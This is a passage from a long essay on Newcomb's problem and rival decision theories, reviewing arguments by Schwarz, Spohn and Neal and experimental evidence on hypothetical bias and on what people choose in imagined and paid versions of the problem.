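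Schwarz also doubts that FDT's instructions are clear. What FDT recommends in a given situation is a matter of mathematics, so evaluating any other option requires supposing something mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition. If FDT recommends one box, supposing that it recommends both would imply that the other box was empty, but also that it held a million dollars or a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no full account of such suppositions. Schwarz wonders why they don't have people suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this" instead, which involves no impossibility.

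He thinks that changing what people want can bring most of the advantages of FDT. Suppose Twinky and her clone are under arrest. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. When each cares only about her own sentence, confessing is better whatever the other does. If Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own, silence is never worse for her, and it is better if the clone is silent too. Similarly, a proud man who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer can refuse to pay and still follow CDT. This is a plausible account of why people often cooperate and resist threats, but it is less helpful to somebody who cares only about money and wants to know what to do about the coin.

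### Acts and commitments

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. Schwarz says which act is best for someone already in the situation. Defenders of the policy view say which commitments a person should have, and they would be right even if keeping a commitment sometimes meant passing up the best available act. On this reading, Paul can agree with both. He should want to be a payer, but if he faces the stranger without any commitment, he should keep his $100.

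He could also make a general commitment today to do, from now on, whatever it would have been best to commit himself to. This goes further than resolute choice because it covers situations he hasn't planned for. If he later pays a driver who rescued him, he can say that he was keeping his earlier commitment, without having to claim that paying was the best act available at the cash machine.

The commitment benefits Paul only if he would really keep it. If making it gives him a 20% chance of becoming someone who would pay the stranger, its expected value before the toss is 0.2 × $4,950, or $990. It is worth nothing if the predictor studied him last year and has already made her prediction.

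This reading narrows the dispute considerably, since the two sides already agree about which commitments and which acts have the best results. They may disagree only about which of the two to call "rational". But Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this description of their view, because they hold that paying the driver is the rational act. Also, a person who has made no commitment still has to decide whether to hand over the money, and telling her that there are two questions doesn't tell her which one to act on.

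### Deciding before the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn, who denied that people can have act credences, thinks no such conflict arises in Newcomb's problem. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he explains that he had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976 but had come to find it self-pitying to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality. He now argues that a follower of causal decision theory should take one box.

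The usual argument for taking both boxes assumes that the player decides after the prediction. Spohn supposes instead that the player decided earlier, and that this decision caused both the prediction and the act. Deciding on one box then causes the million to be there, without any influence running backwards in time. He compares this with a changed version of the story about Susan, who would enjoy smoking, in which the *desire* to smoke causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoke. She would then do well not to want to smoke, and so not to smoke.

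The toxin puzzle fits this account well, since the billionaire asks for a decision before midnight. Spohn holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. A person who really decides tonight to drink the toxin will therefore drink it tomorrow without reconsidering, and she will get the money and become ill.

Newcomb's problem fits Spohn's account less well, because a player may first hear the rules when she is already standing in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along without having thought about it, just as most people believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked them. When she deliberates, she finds out what she was already committed to. He concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

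Viger and colleagues try to repair it by treating a decision as a process that begins before the prediction and ends with the act. They compare this process to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, so it can't affect where the ball lands. But a golfer who plans to save her sore shoulder by stopping at impact will hit bad shots, because the plan spoils the first half of the swing. Likewise, a player who plans to seem like a one-boxer and then take both boxes will already show signs of that plan when the predictor interviews her. Viger and colleagues agree that if she fell ill and sent a friend whom the predictor had never met, the friend should take both boxes.

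On these accounts, imagining the choice is much closer to making it than it seems. Someone who honestly imagines facing Newcomb's problem may be discovering, or settling, what a predictor would expect her to do, though she could still be mistaken. Marta believes in taking one box but expects to take both. Spohn allows that a predictor could tell a real commitment from an apparent one.

Neal objects that both accounts conflict with common sense, since people can change their minds about views they have long held. Viger and colleagues would say that a good predictor foresees such changes. That explains why the predictor is so rarely wrong, but it does not show that a player who changes her mind makes a mistake. If a golfer swings with no thought of stopping and feels a pain in her shoulder just after hitting the ball, she should stop her follow-through. Advice is useful only to a player who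 is still open to persuasion at the last moment, and she is in the same position as the golfer. Taking both boxes will get her $1,000 more than taking one.

### Being the predictor's simulation

Neal sides with two-boxers when the predictor relies on statistics about similar people, but not when she is almost never wrong. He thinks that an accuracy such as 99.99% would require her to simulate the player's thoughts in detail, because the choice might depend on whether a memory happened to surface or a pencil broke. The simulated player would go through the same reasoning before the predictor filled the boxes. A player deciding what to do would then have to consider that he might be the simulation.

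Neal's argument needs three assumptions:

- The simulation is conscious. This follows from *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of.
- Paul can't tell whether he is the real player or the simulation. He gives each an even chance, and his choice is no evidence either way.
- If he is the simulation, he still wants the real Paul to get the money.

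If Paul is real, taking one box loses him $1,000. If he is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. By CDT's method, the advantage of taking one box is therefore 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $499,500. EDT also favours taking one box.

The assumption that Paul has an even chance of being the simulation matters less than the other assumptions. If s is his credence that he is the simulation, taking one box is better whenever s × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × $1,000, so s only has to be above about 0.1%.

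The assumption about what the simulation wants matters a great deal. Suppose that Paul cares only about himself, and that the predictor will switch the simulation off once it has chosen. Taking both boxes gains him $1,000 if he is real, and nothing he does will benefit him if he is the simulation, so he should take both. Neal replies that it would be bizarre for Paul to be indifferent to someone with nearly identical thoughts, especially as he never knows which of the two he is. Neal thinks this indifference might even be incoherent, since a person who cares about his own future already cares about somebody slightly different from who he is now. But decision theorists usually take a person's desires as given, and a selfish simulation doesn't seem impossible.

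Neal accepts that the simulation may never be feasible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and he suspects that for some people even a very good simulation would often choose differently. (A predictor could copy an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary computer exactly, but he doubts that the right choice for it must be the right choice for a human.) If the predictor makes up for imperfect simulation by running three simulations and going with the majority, the best policy is to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal thinks this gain counts against the idea that Paul and his simulations are one person who must make one choice.

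One could also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. The player is supposed to know that her choice comes after the predictor has filled the boxes, and Paul doesn't know that. Neal anticipates this objection and says that, read strictly, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. Either way, taking one box here follows from CDT's usual rule, because Paul's choice might cause the million to be there.

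Neal hopes this will undermine the case for EDT, because much of EDT's appeal comes from how attractive taking one box looks when the predictor is almost perfect. However, people may find taking one box attractive without suspecting that they are simulations. The argument also doesn't apply to Twinky, who knows she isn't a simulation of her clone. If she cares only about her own sentence, she should still confess under CDT, however alike the two are.

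It does apply to the stranger with the coin. Suppose he predicts Paul's choice by simulating how Paul responds to the request for $100, and runs the simulation only if the coin lands heads. Then Paul can't be sure that the coin landed tails, even when he is told it did. If he is real, paying costs him $100, and if he is the simulation, paying earns the real Paul $10,000. With an even chance of each, paying is worth $4,950, the same as being a payer was worth before the toss. But the original case was hard only because Paul knew that the coin had landed tails, and in this version he doesn't know that.

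## Forecasting what one would really do

Marta based her 70% chance of staying in bed on ten mornings she had lived through. People who read thought experiments seldom have such a record. No stranger has ever asked them for $100 over a coin toss, so they have to imagine the request and report what they seem to choose. Economists and psychologists have tested how well such answers match what people do when the outcome is real, and they call the difference between the answers and the behavior *hypothetical bias*.

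Most of their experiments give an imagined case to one group and the real situation to another, which shows how far off the imagined answers are on average. To find out whether Marta's answer predicts her own behavior, a researcher has to ask her first and then watch her, which fewer studies do.

### Imagined and real money

The results are mixed for choices about money. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) cites a review of 36 studies that compared imagined with real payments. In 26 of them, the typical choice differed between the two on at least one measure. The gap is especially large for public goods such as environmental protection, where people overstate what they would pay by an average of 35% to 200%, depending on the estimate.

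Other experiments find little or no difference. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, mention several, including one by Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011) on *social discounting*, the tendency to give up less for people one is less close to. They also ran their own test with the *dictator game*, in which one person divides a sum with a stranger who has no say. They recruited 1,195 people in the UK online to divide £1 each: 380 played for real money, 406 had a one-in-ten chance of payment, and 409 played for nothing. All three groups gave away about 42p on average, but the unpaid group's choices were clustered more tightly around an even split, and fewer of them gave away everything.

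In 2025 the researchers repeated the game with £5 and 308 new people. This time, those playing for real money gave £1.57 on average, compared with £2.05 in the unpaid group. People with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave £2.12, close to the unpaid average. Brañas-Garza and colleagues think that £1 was too little to affect anyone's choice, and so was a one-in-ten chance of £5, which is worth 50p on average.

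They also checked whether people understand what "hypothetical" means. Another 299 people each read one of three sets of instructions for an unpaid £5 game. Before dividing the money, they estimated how likely it was that anyone would really receive it.

| Instructions | Average estimate that the money was real | Share who expected no real money | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine this situation | 40% | 10% | £1.82 |
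| The payments are hypothetical | 30% | Under 30% | £1.64 |
| The money is not real | 10% | 70% | £2.03 |

Many people in "hypothetical" experiments therefore half expect to be paid. The figures also make the £5 result look less reliable. People who read that the payments were hypothetical gave £2.05 in one experiment and £1.64 in another a fortnight later. The second amount is hardly more than the £1.57 that people gave when the money was real. Perhaps the question about payment had made them think of real money.

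Fitzgerald has a different objection to dropping real payments. Even if imagined and real choices are the same on average, people may respond differently to a change in the case. Suppose that researchers want to know whether people give more to a stranger whose name they know, and get these invented results:

| | Unnamed stranger | Named stranger | Average | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
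| Real money | 30% | 50% | 40% | +20 points |
| Imagined money | 40% | 40% | 40% | None |

If real and imagined choices have the same average but names affect only the real ones, a test that looked only at the averages would find no hypothetical bias. But anyone who relied on the imagined choices would wrongly conclude that names make no difference. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments and found that the bias in the average and the bias in the effect being tested sometimes had opposite signs. This matters for thought experiments too, because philosophers often change one feature of a case to see whether the answer changes.

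### Sparing someone pain

The gap can be much larger when the choice is a moral one. In an experiment by FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, volunteers received £20 and could spend up to £1 in each of twenty rounds to weaken an electric shock to another person. Spending the full £1 prevented the shock. At the end, they could multiply whatever they had left by up to ten. They had met the other person and felt a mild sample shock, and after each decision they watched a video of the person's hand. (The video was a recording, and the other person was working with the researchers.)

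The 20 people who did this for real kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep £1.53 on average.

The two groups weren't answering quite the same question, though. The researchers asked the readers whether they would keep their £20 or spend it to stop all the shocks. The average and spread of the answers are almost exactly what one would get if two of the 26 readers had kept everything and the rest nothing. People in the real version could choose to keep part of the money in every round, and all of them kept something. Part of the £11 gap may therefore come from comparing an all-or-nothing choice with one that allowed partial amounts.

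FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imagined version more like the real one in steps. They gave 63 people a longer description and took 18 others through the twenty rounds on a computer. Another 15 met the other volunteer, felt the sample shock and went through all the rounds, imagining only the money and the later shocks. People kept more money at each step, and the last group kept about as much as those playing for real. A group of 15 is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but it is large enough to detect a gap of £11.

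Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a version of the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. They brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages wired to a shock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. After 20 seconds a painful shock would go to the five, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the one. Only 16% of the students left the button alone, compared with 34% of another 83 who just read about the choice. (No mouse received a shock.)

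The students who came to the laboratory had also judged ten imaginary dilemmas a week or two earlier. Those judgements did not reliably predict whether they would press the button, but did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. One weakness of the study is that the students were, on average, 55% sure that no shock would follow, so the choice was only partly real for many of them.

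Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected that this was not the first such comparison, since they had published several from 2014 on. A follow-up, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, replaced the mice with people. Its 794 participants could let two volunteers receive a painful shock or give it to a third instead. This time people's answers to imaginary dilemmas predicted their real choices "moderately", though Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the degree "very modest". The follow-up is the better guide because it is larger and its victims are human. Imagined answers are therefore only weak evidence of what a person will do.

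The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn reports that a person's first decision did not predict the second. This is compatible with two-thirds choosing the same way twice, because repeats are common when one option is popular. If 80% of people choose it each time and the two choices are unrelated, 68% will still repeat their choice. Even a real choice that a person made a few minutes earlier can be a poor basis for a forecast if what happened in between has given her a new reason.

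### Forecasts of one's own good conduct

Someone who answers an imaginary dilemma may not mean her answer as a forecast. Epley and Dunning (2000) studied explicit forecasts in *Feeling "holier than thou"*. Before a charity's flower sale, students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil and how many of their fellow students would. Dunning (2013) gives the results, along with those of similar studies, in *The paradox of knowing*.

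| Act | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up a spilled jigsaw, when alone | About 90% | 72% | 50% |
| The same, in a group of three | About 90% | 50% | 23% |

People expected too much of themselves in every case. They also expected too much of others, though by less. In the jigsaw study, they expected having company to reduce other people's helping by 22 percentage points, fairly close to the actual 27, but expected it to have no effect on their own. This forecasting error is the kind of mistake Fitzgerald warns about.

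Forecasts that are too high can still distinguish people who will act from people who won't. In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts of their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.51 with turnout, compared with 0.48 for forecasts by somebody who knew only five things about their attitude to the election. Knowing more about themselves did not seem to help people much.

Predictions about other people can also be badly wrong. FeldmanHall and colleagues described their shock experiment to 88 people and asked whether participants would do more or less harm when the choice was real. Of the 88, 74% expected less harm, but participants did more.

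People don't always flatter themselves when they predict their own behavior, so a forecaster who discounted every good intention would sometimes be too harsh. Dunning describes a summer school on Mallorca where children forecast how many sweets they would give away. A week later, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had said, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave about as many. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists*, found a similar difference in three studies of generosity and politeness. Bø and Sjåstad (2024), in *Revisiting the moral forecasting error*, set out to repeat an experiment in which people had behaved *more* honestly than they predicted.

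### What causes the gap

The most obvious explanation for why people choose differently in real life than in imagined cases is that imagined choices stir less emotion. Imagined money may tempt people less than real money, and imagined pain may upset them less than real pain. A brain-imaging study described in Discover magazine found that real moral choices engaged areas involved in emotion and social feeling, while imagined ones engaged a network that people use for imagining, though the magazine called the results "a bit messy". As a more everyday example, Scopelliti (2015) mentions that people overestimate how willing they will be to perform in public.

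Researchers can test for missing emotion by making the experience more vivid while keeping the outcome imaginary, as FeldmanHall and colleagues did. Their result suggests that vividness matters, but their richest version also gave people information about the shock. Participants in the real version rated the sample shock at only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. People who have felt it may worry less about the other person because they know it is mild. Telling some readers that rating without giving them the shock would help separate the effect of knowing it is mild from the effect of feeling it.

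Another possible cause is that generous answers cost nothing when no real money is at stake. The dictator games tested this by changing only the payment, and the £5 result gives this explanation some support. But it can't explain the whole gap in the shock experiment, because people in the most realistic imagined version weren't generous even though generosity would have cost them nothing.

People may also want to look good. Researchers could test this by varying whether anyone will see the answers, or by rewarding accurate forecasts so that boasting means losing the reward. If the forecasts stay too high under a reward, the forecasters probably believe them. But the reward has to be small compared with the sacrifice the act requires. Otherwise it gives people a motive to make their forecasts come true, as happened when Marta's flatmate offered her bets on staying in bed.

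Finally, people may neglect how others have behaved in the same situation. Dunning reports that students who forecast someone else's exam result rely on that person's past marks, but give too much weight to the mark they are aiming for when they forecast their own. People may not know how others behaved, or may think it doesn't apply to them. Telling some of them before they make a forecast would distinguish these two explanations, since it should correct only the forecasts of people who didn't know.

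A study of household budgets points towards the second explanation. People thought a service that monitored their spending would hardly help them meet their budget, but would make others 17% more likely to meet theirs. When the researchers randomly assigned people to the service, it made them about 11% more likely to succeed, so people had underestimated its effect on themselves even though they knew that such help works.

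Some people may also state a verdict as if it were a forecast, as Marta did when she said "I'd take one box". Tassy, Oullier and Mancini (2013), in *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas*, asked 240 people about 24 dilemmas, either whether an act was acceptable or whether they would do it. Their closeness to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. Asking the same people both questions would help separate their verdicts from their forecasts.

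### Making a better forecast

Marta might use these findings to forecast her own behavior. Suppose she is about to pass a charity's flower stall. She approves of the charity and feels 90% sure she will buy a daffodil.

1. *Begin with how people like her have behaved when the choice was real.* In Epley and Dunning's study, 43% of students bought a daffodil.
2. *Adjust for her own record.* She has passed ten charity stalls this year and given money at two of them.
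3. *Distrust a forecast that matches her ideals.* The 90% is what she would like to be true.

She can combine the first two steps by treating the group's record as if it were a number of extra occasions of her own. Let b be the share of people who do the act, m the number of occasions she counts this as, and k the number of times she has done it herself in n chances. Then:

- Forecast = (m × b + k) / (m + n)

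If she counts the group's record as ten occasions, her forecast is (4.3 + 2) / 20, or 31.5%. She should choose a higher m if people like her mostly behave alike, or if her own past cases were rather different from this one. The exact number doesn't matter much here, since the forecast is 28% with m at 5 and 35% with m at 20.

Marta's good intention should raise the forecast, but the same study limits how much. Of every 100 students, 83 said they would buy a daffodil and 43 did. Even if all 43 buyers had said they would, so had 40 of the 57 non-buyers, or 70%. Buyers were therefore at most 1.43 times as likely as non-buyers to have said yes. If that holds for people with her record, Marta's intention raises the forecast from 31.5% to at most 40%.

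A no could be much stronger evidence than a yes. If all the buyers had said yes, then all 17 students who said no were right. Wishful thinking is also a less likely explanation when someone who approves of the charity admits that she will probably walk past.

Marta also has to choose the right people to compare herself with. A forecast of whether she would help with the spilled jigsaw should start at 50% if she is alone and at 23% if she is in a group, though she may feel equally helpful in both. She should look for records of what people did, because guesses about others can be badly wrong, as they were for the 88 people who heard about the shock experiment. If there is no record, she can ask somebody who knows her. Dunning cites a study in which students' roommates and parents predicted the length of the students' romances better than the students did.

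Imagining the case in more detail may also help a person predict what she would do, especially if she can act out part of it. Someone who wonders whether she would leave $1,000 on a table could put real cash on one and walk away. For cases as strange as Newcomb's problem, even the closest records of actual choices involve much smaller stakes or less impressive predictors, so any forecast should have a wide margin of error.

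At the flower stall, though, Marta has a usable forecast of about 40%. To do better, she can put the money in her coat pocket before she leaves home.

### A real choice need not be a better one

If a person does something other than what they imagined, their imagined answer was wrong as a forecast. But none of these studies can show that the real choice is more rational, though the term "hypothetical bias" can suggest that the imagined answer is a mistake and the real choice corrects it.

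Suppose Paul reads about the shock experiment and says that he would spend all £20 to spare the other person. A month later he takes part for real and keeps £12. He may have learned from the sample shock that it barely hurts, and decided that gaining up to £120 justified causing a stranger a little discomfort. In that case his real choice was better informed than his answer. Or he may still have thought that he ought to spend it all, but been unable to give up the money once he had it. Then his answer was the better judgement, and he failed to act on it.

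Paul ends up with £12 in both stories, so we can't tell from the amount which is true. Asking him why he kept the money might show whether he had changed his mind or given in to temptation. If he had changed his mind, we would still have to consider whether a chance of £120 is worth someone else's pain. Running the experiment on another thousand people would give a better estimate of how many keep the money, but it wouldn't answer that question.

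## What people choose in Newcomb's problem, imagined and paid

Newcomb's problem, unlike a dictator game, is hard to run exactly as described, because few researchers could afford to offer hundreds of people $1 million each. Most of the evidence comes from people who only imagined the boxes, and the rest from games for a few dollars or less.

### Readers, students and philosophers

Before Nozick published the problem in 1969, he tried it on many friends and students. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes him as saying that nearly all of them found the answer obvious, but that they "seem to divide almost evenly" over what it was. After Martin Gardner discussed the problem in *Scientific American*, 652 readers sent in their opinions. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 483 of them (74%) said they would take one box.

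These readers cared enough to write in, and they had just read an argument for each side in the magazine, so many were probably reporting which argument they preferred. Others had their own reasons. The novelist Isaac Asimov wanted to take both boxes to assert his free will and snub the predictor, whom he identified with God. Anyone counting answers would group him with Paul, although his reason had nothing to do with the money.

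MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. Some may have supposed that their choice could affect the earlier prediction. Dilip Ninan has argued that even a slight suspicion of this makes one-boxing sensible under CDT. One-boxing pays $999,000 more than two-boxing if the choice controls the contents of the box and $1,000 less if it doesn't, so a follower of CDT should take one box if she thinks the chance of control is greater than one in a thousand.

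In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31% towards one-boxing, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*. The rest were unsure, didn't know the problem or held some other view. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* breaks down an earlier survey by group. Undergraduates slightly favoured one box, by 18.4% to 16.1%, while faculty favoured two, by 31.4% to 21.3%. Specialists in decision theory leaned further towards two. Studying philosophy may lead people to take both boxes, or people who already favour both may be more likely to stay in the field. Asking the same students before and after a course would help to show which explanation is right.

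The same post gives a reason someone might take one box without being convinced by EDT. The million is so much larger than the thousand that a person with only modest confidence in a theory that favours one-boxing might follow it to be safe.

### Two versions of a game show

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two experiments with US residents, who received $1 or $1.50 for their time but only imagined the choice. They read that they were on a game show whose host offered them $1,000. A machine that had made two million predictions without a mistake had already predicted whether they would take it. If it had predicted that they would refuse, $1 million had gone into their bank account; otherwise, nothing had. They were then asked, "What do you do?" Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing.

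In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (84.8%) refused the money. In the second, only 31 of 92 (33.7%) did. The researchers had changed three things:

- *The story.* They added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about people before they arrive and bases its predictions on that. This was meant to stop participants from thinking that their choice could influence the prediction.
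- *The comprehension questions.* The first experiment asked only what people would receive if the machine predicted correctly. The second also asked what they would receive if it was wrong.
- *The recruitment website.* They used Amazon Mechanical Turk for the first experiment and Prolific for the second.

The researchers think the questions made the most difference. Someone who considers only correct predictions compares $1 million for refusing with $1,000 for accepting. If she also works out what happens when the machine is wrong, she is more likely to notice that accepting pays $1,000 more whether or not the million has arrived. The researchers suspect that people otherwise treat two things that nearly always go together as cause and effect, even if they wouldn't say that one causes the other.

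This is plausible, but the researchers made all three changes at once, so the experiments can't show how much each one mattered. A better test would recruit everyone from the same website and randomly vary the extra sentence and the number of questions.

The results also leave out about 71% of the participants in each experiment. The researchers excluded 244 of 343 people from the first and 228 of 320 from the second for ignoring instructions, failing attention checks or getting a comprehension question wrong. Excluding people who misunderstood the case is reasonable, but participants also had to answer four questions about an unrelated story, so some of those excluded may have understood the game show. If everyone excluded from the second experiment had refused the money, the overall share refusing it would have been 81%, and if none of them had, it would have been 10%. The second experiment's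 harder test may also have selected people who are good at working through payoffs, and they might have taken the money whatever questions they were asked.

After choosing, participants imagined waking up with no memory of their choice and said which one they would prefer to learn they had made.

| | Would prefer to learn they had refused | Would prefer to learn they had accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, refused | 76 | 8 |
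| First experiment, accepted | 6 | 9 |
| Second experiment, refused | 30 | 1 |
| Second experiment, accepted | 5 | 56 |

Only 11 of the 76 people who took the money answered as Paul would, saying they hoped to learn that they had refused it. The researchers conclude that two-boxers without philosophical training generally don't separate how good it would be to learn they had chosen an option from how good it would be to choose it.

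Other explanations are possible. Some people may just have wanted to hear that they had stuck to the decision they had made a moment earlier. Others may have thought that because their choice couldn't affect the million, it wasn't evidence about the million either. Learning that they had accepted would then mean only that they were $1,000 richer. Given the machine's record, they would be wrong about the evidence, but they could still understand the difference between news and choices. Researchers could check for this mistake by asking people how likely the million is to be in the account of someone who accepted, and of someone who refused.

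The researchers used the unrelated story, about a pill, to test whether two-boxers are more likely than one-boxers to prefer their pains in the past and their pleasures in the future. They thought this was possible because two-boxers treat the past as irrelevant to their choice. They found no link. In the second experiment, 38% of two-boxers and 42% of one-boxers had this preference.

### Playing for points

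People played Shafir and Tversky's experiment for money, though it is sometimes grouped with the imagined cases. According to Neal, 40 people answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas and then got one more chance to collect points. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 or none. They read that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted this choice. Of the people who had taken only Box B, 92% had supposedly found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. Participants earned about $6 on average for the whole session, and Neal estimates that around a dollar was at stake in this last choice.

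In all, 65% took only Box B. Given the figures they had read, this is the better choice under EDT, since one-boxing would earn 230 points on average and two-boxing 62.5. But both the figures and the program were invented.

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky explain the choice to take only Box B by *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as if they could influence something they don't really believe they can. In their prisoner's dilemmas, some people cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had chosen, although they would have refused if they had known, whichever choice it was. Similarly, a person might take both boxes if she knew that Box B was full, and also if she knew that it was empty, but take only Box B when she didn't know.

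Showing some players the contents would reveal whether people really choose this way. If those players took both boxes, that wouldn't prove magical thinking, because Marta, who follows EDT, would also take both once she could see inside.

Neal doubts that the players thought hard about the problem. The whole session took about 40 minutes, and the stakes were so low that they had little reason to question the program's record.

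### An AI that made no predictions

Naito and Shirado ran four online studies with 1,305 people for *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026). In the two studies with a single paid choice, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI had predicted their choice and put $3 in Box B if it expected them to take only that box. Others read that a random device had determined what was in Box B. Nobody was told how accurate the AI was.

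| | AI said to fill the box | Random device said to fill the box |
|---|---|---|
| First study (200 people) | 41% one-boxed | 26% one-boxed |
| Second study (601 people), no interaction | 45% one-boxed | 15% one-boxed |
| Second study, after interaction | 42% one-boxed | 15% one-boxed |

In the interaction with the AI, people had eight exchanges with a chatbot that was instructed to make them feel "understood" and "predicted", and to finish by saying that it knew what they would do next. The conversation did not make people more likely to one-box.

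The AI didn't predict anything. In the first study, the software always put $3 in the box for people in the AI group, so the two-boxers among them got $4 and the one-boxers got $3. The argument that one-boxers end up richer would not have held here.

When a random device had filled the other box, 15% to 26% of people left the extra dollar behind, although neither EDT nor CDT recommends it. Perhaps they misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. Some of the one-boxers in the AI groups probably had no better reason. Naito and Shirado say that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their behaviour, but the comparison with the random groups suggests a smaller share, because mentioning an AI raised one-boxing by 15 percentage points in the first study and by 27 to 30 in the second.

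One-boxers and two-boxers in the second study gave similar estimates of how well the AI would predict them. After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants estimated how often the AI would match their choice if they started afresh 100 times, and the average was about 62. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups reasoned differently, with one-boxers treating their choice as evidence of the prediction and two-boxers treating it as independent.

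However, with prizes of $1 and $3, EDT favours one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 62% accuracy, it favours two-boxing, which is worth $2.14 on average, compared with $1.86 for one-boxing. Some participants no doubt thought the AI was more accurate than that, but one-boxers were no more confident than two-boxers on average, so EDT can't explain all of their choices.

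Their comments suggest other reasons. One wrote that, assuming the AI was highly accurate, they had to "commit fully to Box B" to get the most money, which is how Marta would reason. Another expected the AI to predict a careful choice, "so I did the opposite." If the AI did predict that, Box B was empty and taking it alone earned nothing.

Naito and Shirado also asked participants in the second study which choice was more rational, but their paper does not report the answers. Comparing those answers with the participants' choices would show how many were like Marta, who thinks one option is best but expects to take the other.

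In another study, 201 people played five rounds. When the AI always "predicted" two-boxing, Box B was empty every time, and by the last round one-boxing had fallen to 31%. That was still about twice the rate in the second study's random groups. But playing repeatedly changes the problem, because a follower of CDT might leave the dollar behind in an early round in the hope of teaching the AI to expect one-boxing later.

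The remaining study did not pay participants according to their choices. Its 303 participants imagined everyday situations, such as a phone company that has already given a discount to customers it predicted would use little data, and then offers everyone a coupon for free data. Turning down the coupon is equivalent to one-boxing. Participants made the one-boxing choice 27% of the time when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. The AI figure is lower than in the paid games, but the situations also differed, so this doesn't show that payment encourages one-boxing. For example, some people might have distrusted the coupon.

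### Making the prediction real

People may be predictable enough for an experimenter to fill the boxes according to a real prediction. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) recorded how people moved a computer mouse while they learned about the problem and made their choice. From these movements, the researchers could predict 73% of the decisions before people made them. How impressive this is depends on how evenly the choices were divided. If 70% of people took the same option, always guessing that option would be right 70% of the time.

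After their experiment, Shafir and Tversky also found that a simple rule based on people's earlier answers would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using data from the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with others. But even a much less accurate rule would be enough to set up Newcomb's problem with the original prizes.

Neal explains how an unscrupulous experimenter could build a real predictor. Since imagined answers may not match behaviour, the experimenter falsely tells a first group that a predictor is right 70% of the time and watches what they choose. If the experimenter could have predicted only 65% of those choices from facts about people's backgrounds, the experimenter tells a new group 65%, and repeats the process until the predictor can achieve the stated accuracy. From then on, the game can be genuine. Neal admits that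 practical, ethical and financial obstacles make this unlikely to happen.

### Does payment change the choice?

The paid and unpaid results are hard to compare because the studies also differed in many other ways. The last column below gives the predictor accuracy above which EDT favours taking one box, assuming the predictor is equally accurate about both choices.

| Experiment | Paid? | Prizes | One-boxing | Accuracy EDT requires |
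|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game show, first version | No | $1,000 and $1 million | 85% | 50.05% |
| Game show, second version | No | $1,000 and $1 million | 34% | 50.05% |
| Shafir and Tversky | Yes | 20 and 250 points | 65% | 54% |
| Naito and Shirado, AI groups in the first two studies | Yes | $1 and $3 | 41–45% | 66.7% |

Both paid results fall between the two unpaid ones. Either of two differences unrelated to whether the money was real may explain why Naito and Shirado's participants one-boxed less often than Shafir and Tversky's. Naito and Shirado's Box B was worth less compared with Box A, and nobody told their participants that the predictor had a good record.

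To isolate the effect of payment, researchers would have to randomly assign people to imagine a Newcomb problem or play the same one for money. No such experiment seems to exist, or at least none is easy to find. Adding an unpaid group to Naito and Shirado's design would be simple. Payment might make people more careful as well as change how they respond to a prediction. To separate these effects, a random device should fill the box for some people in both the paid and unpaid groups. Nearly 400 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% one-boxing.

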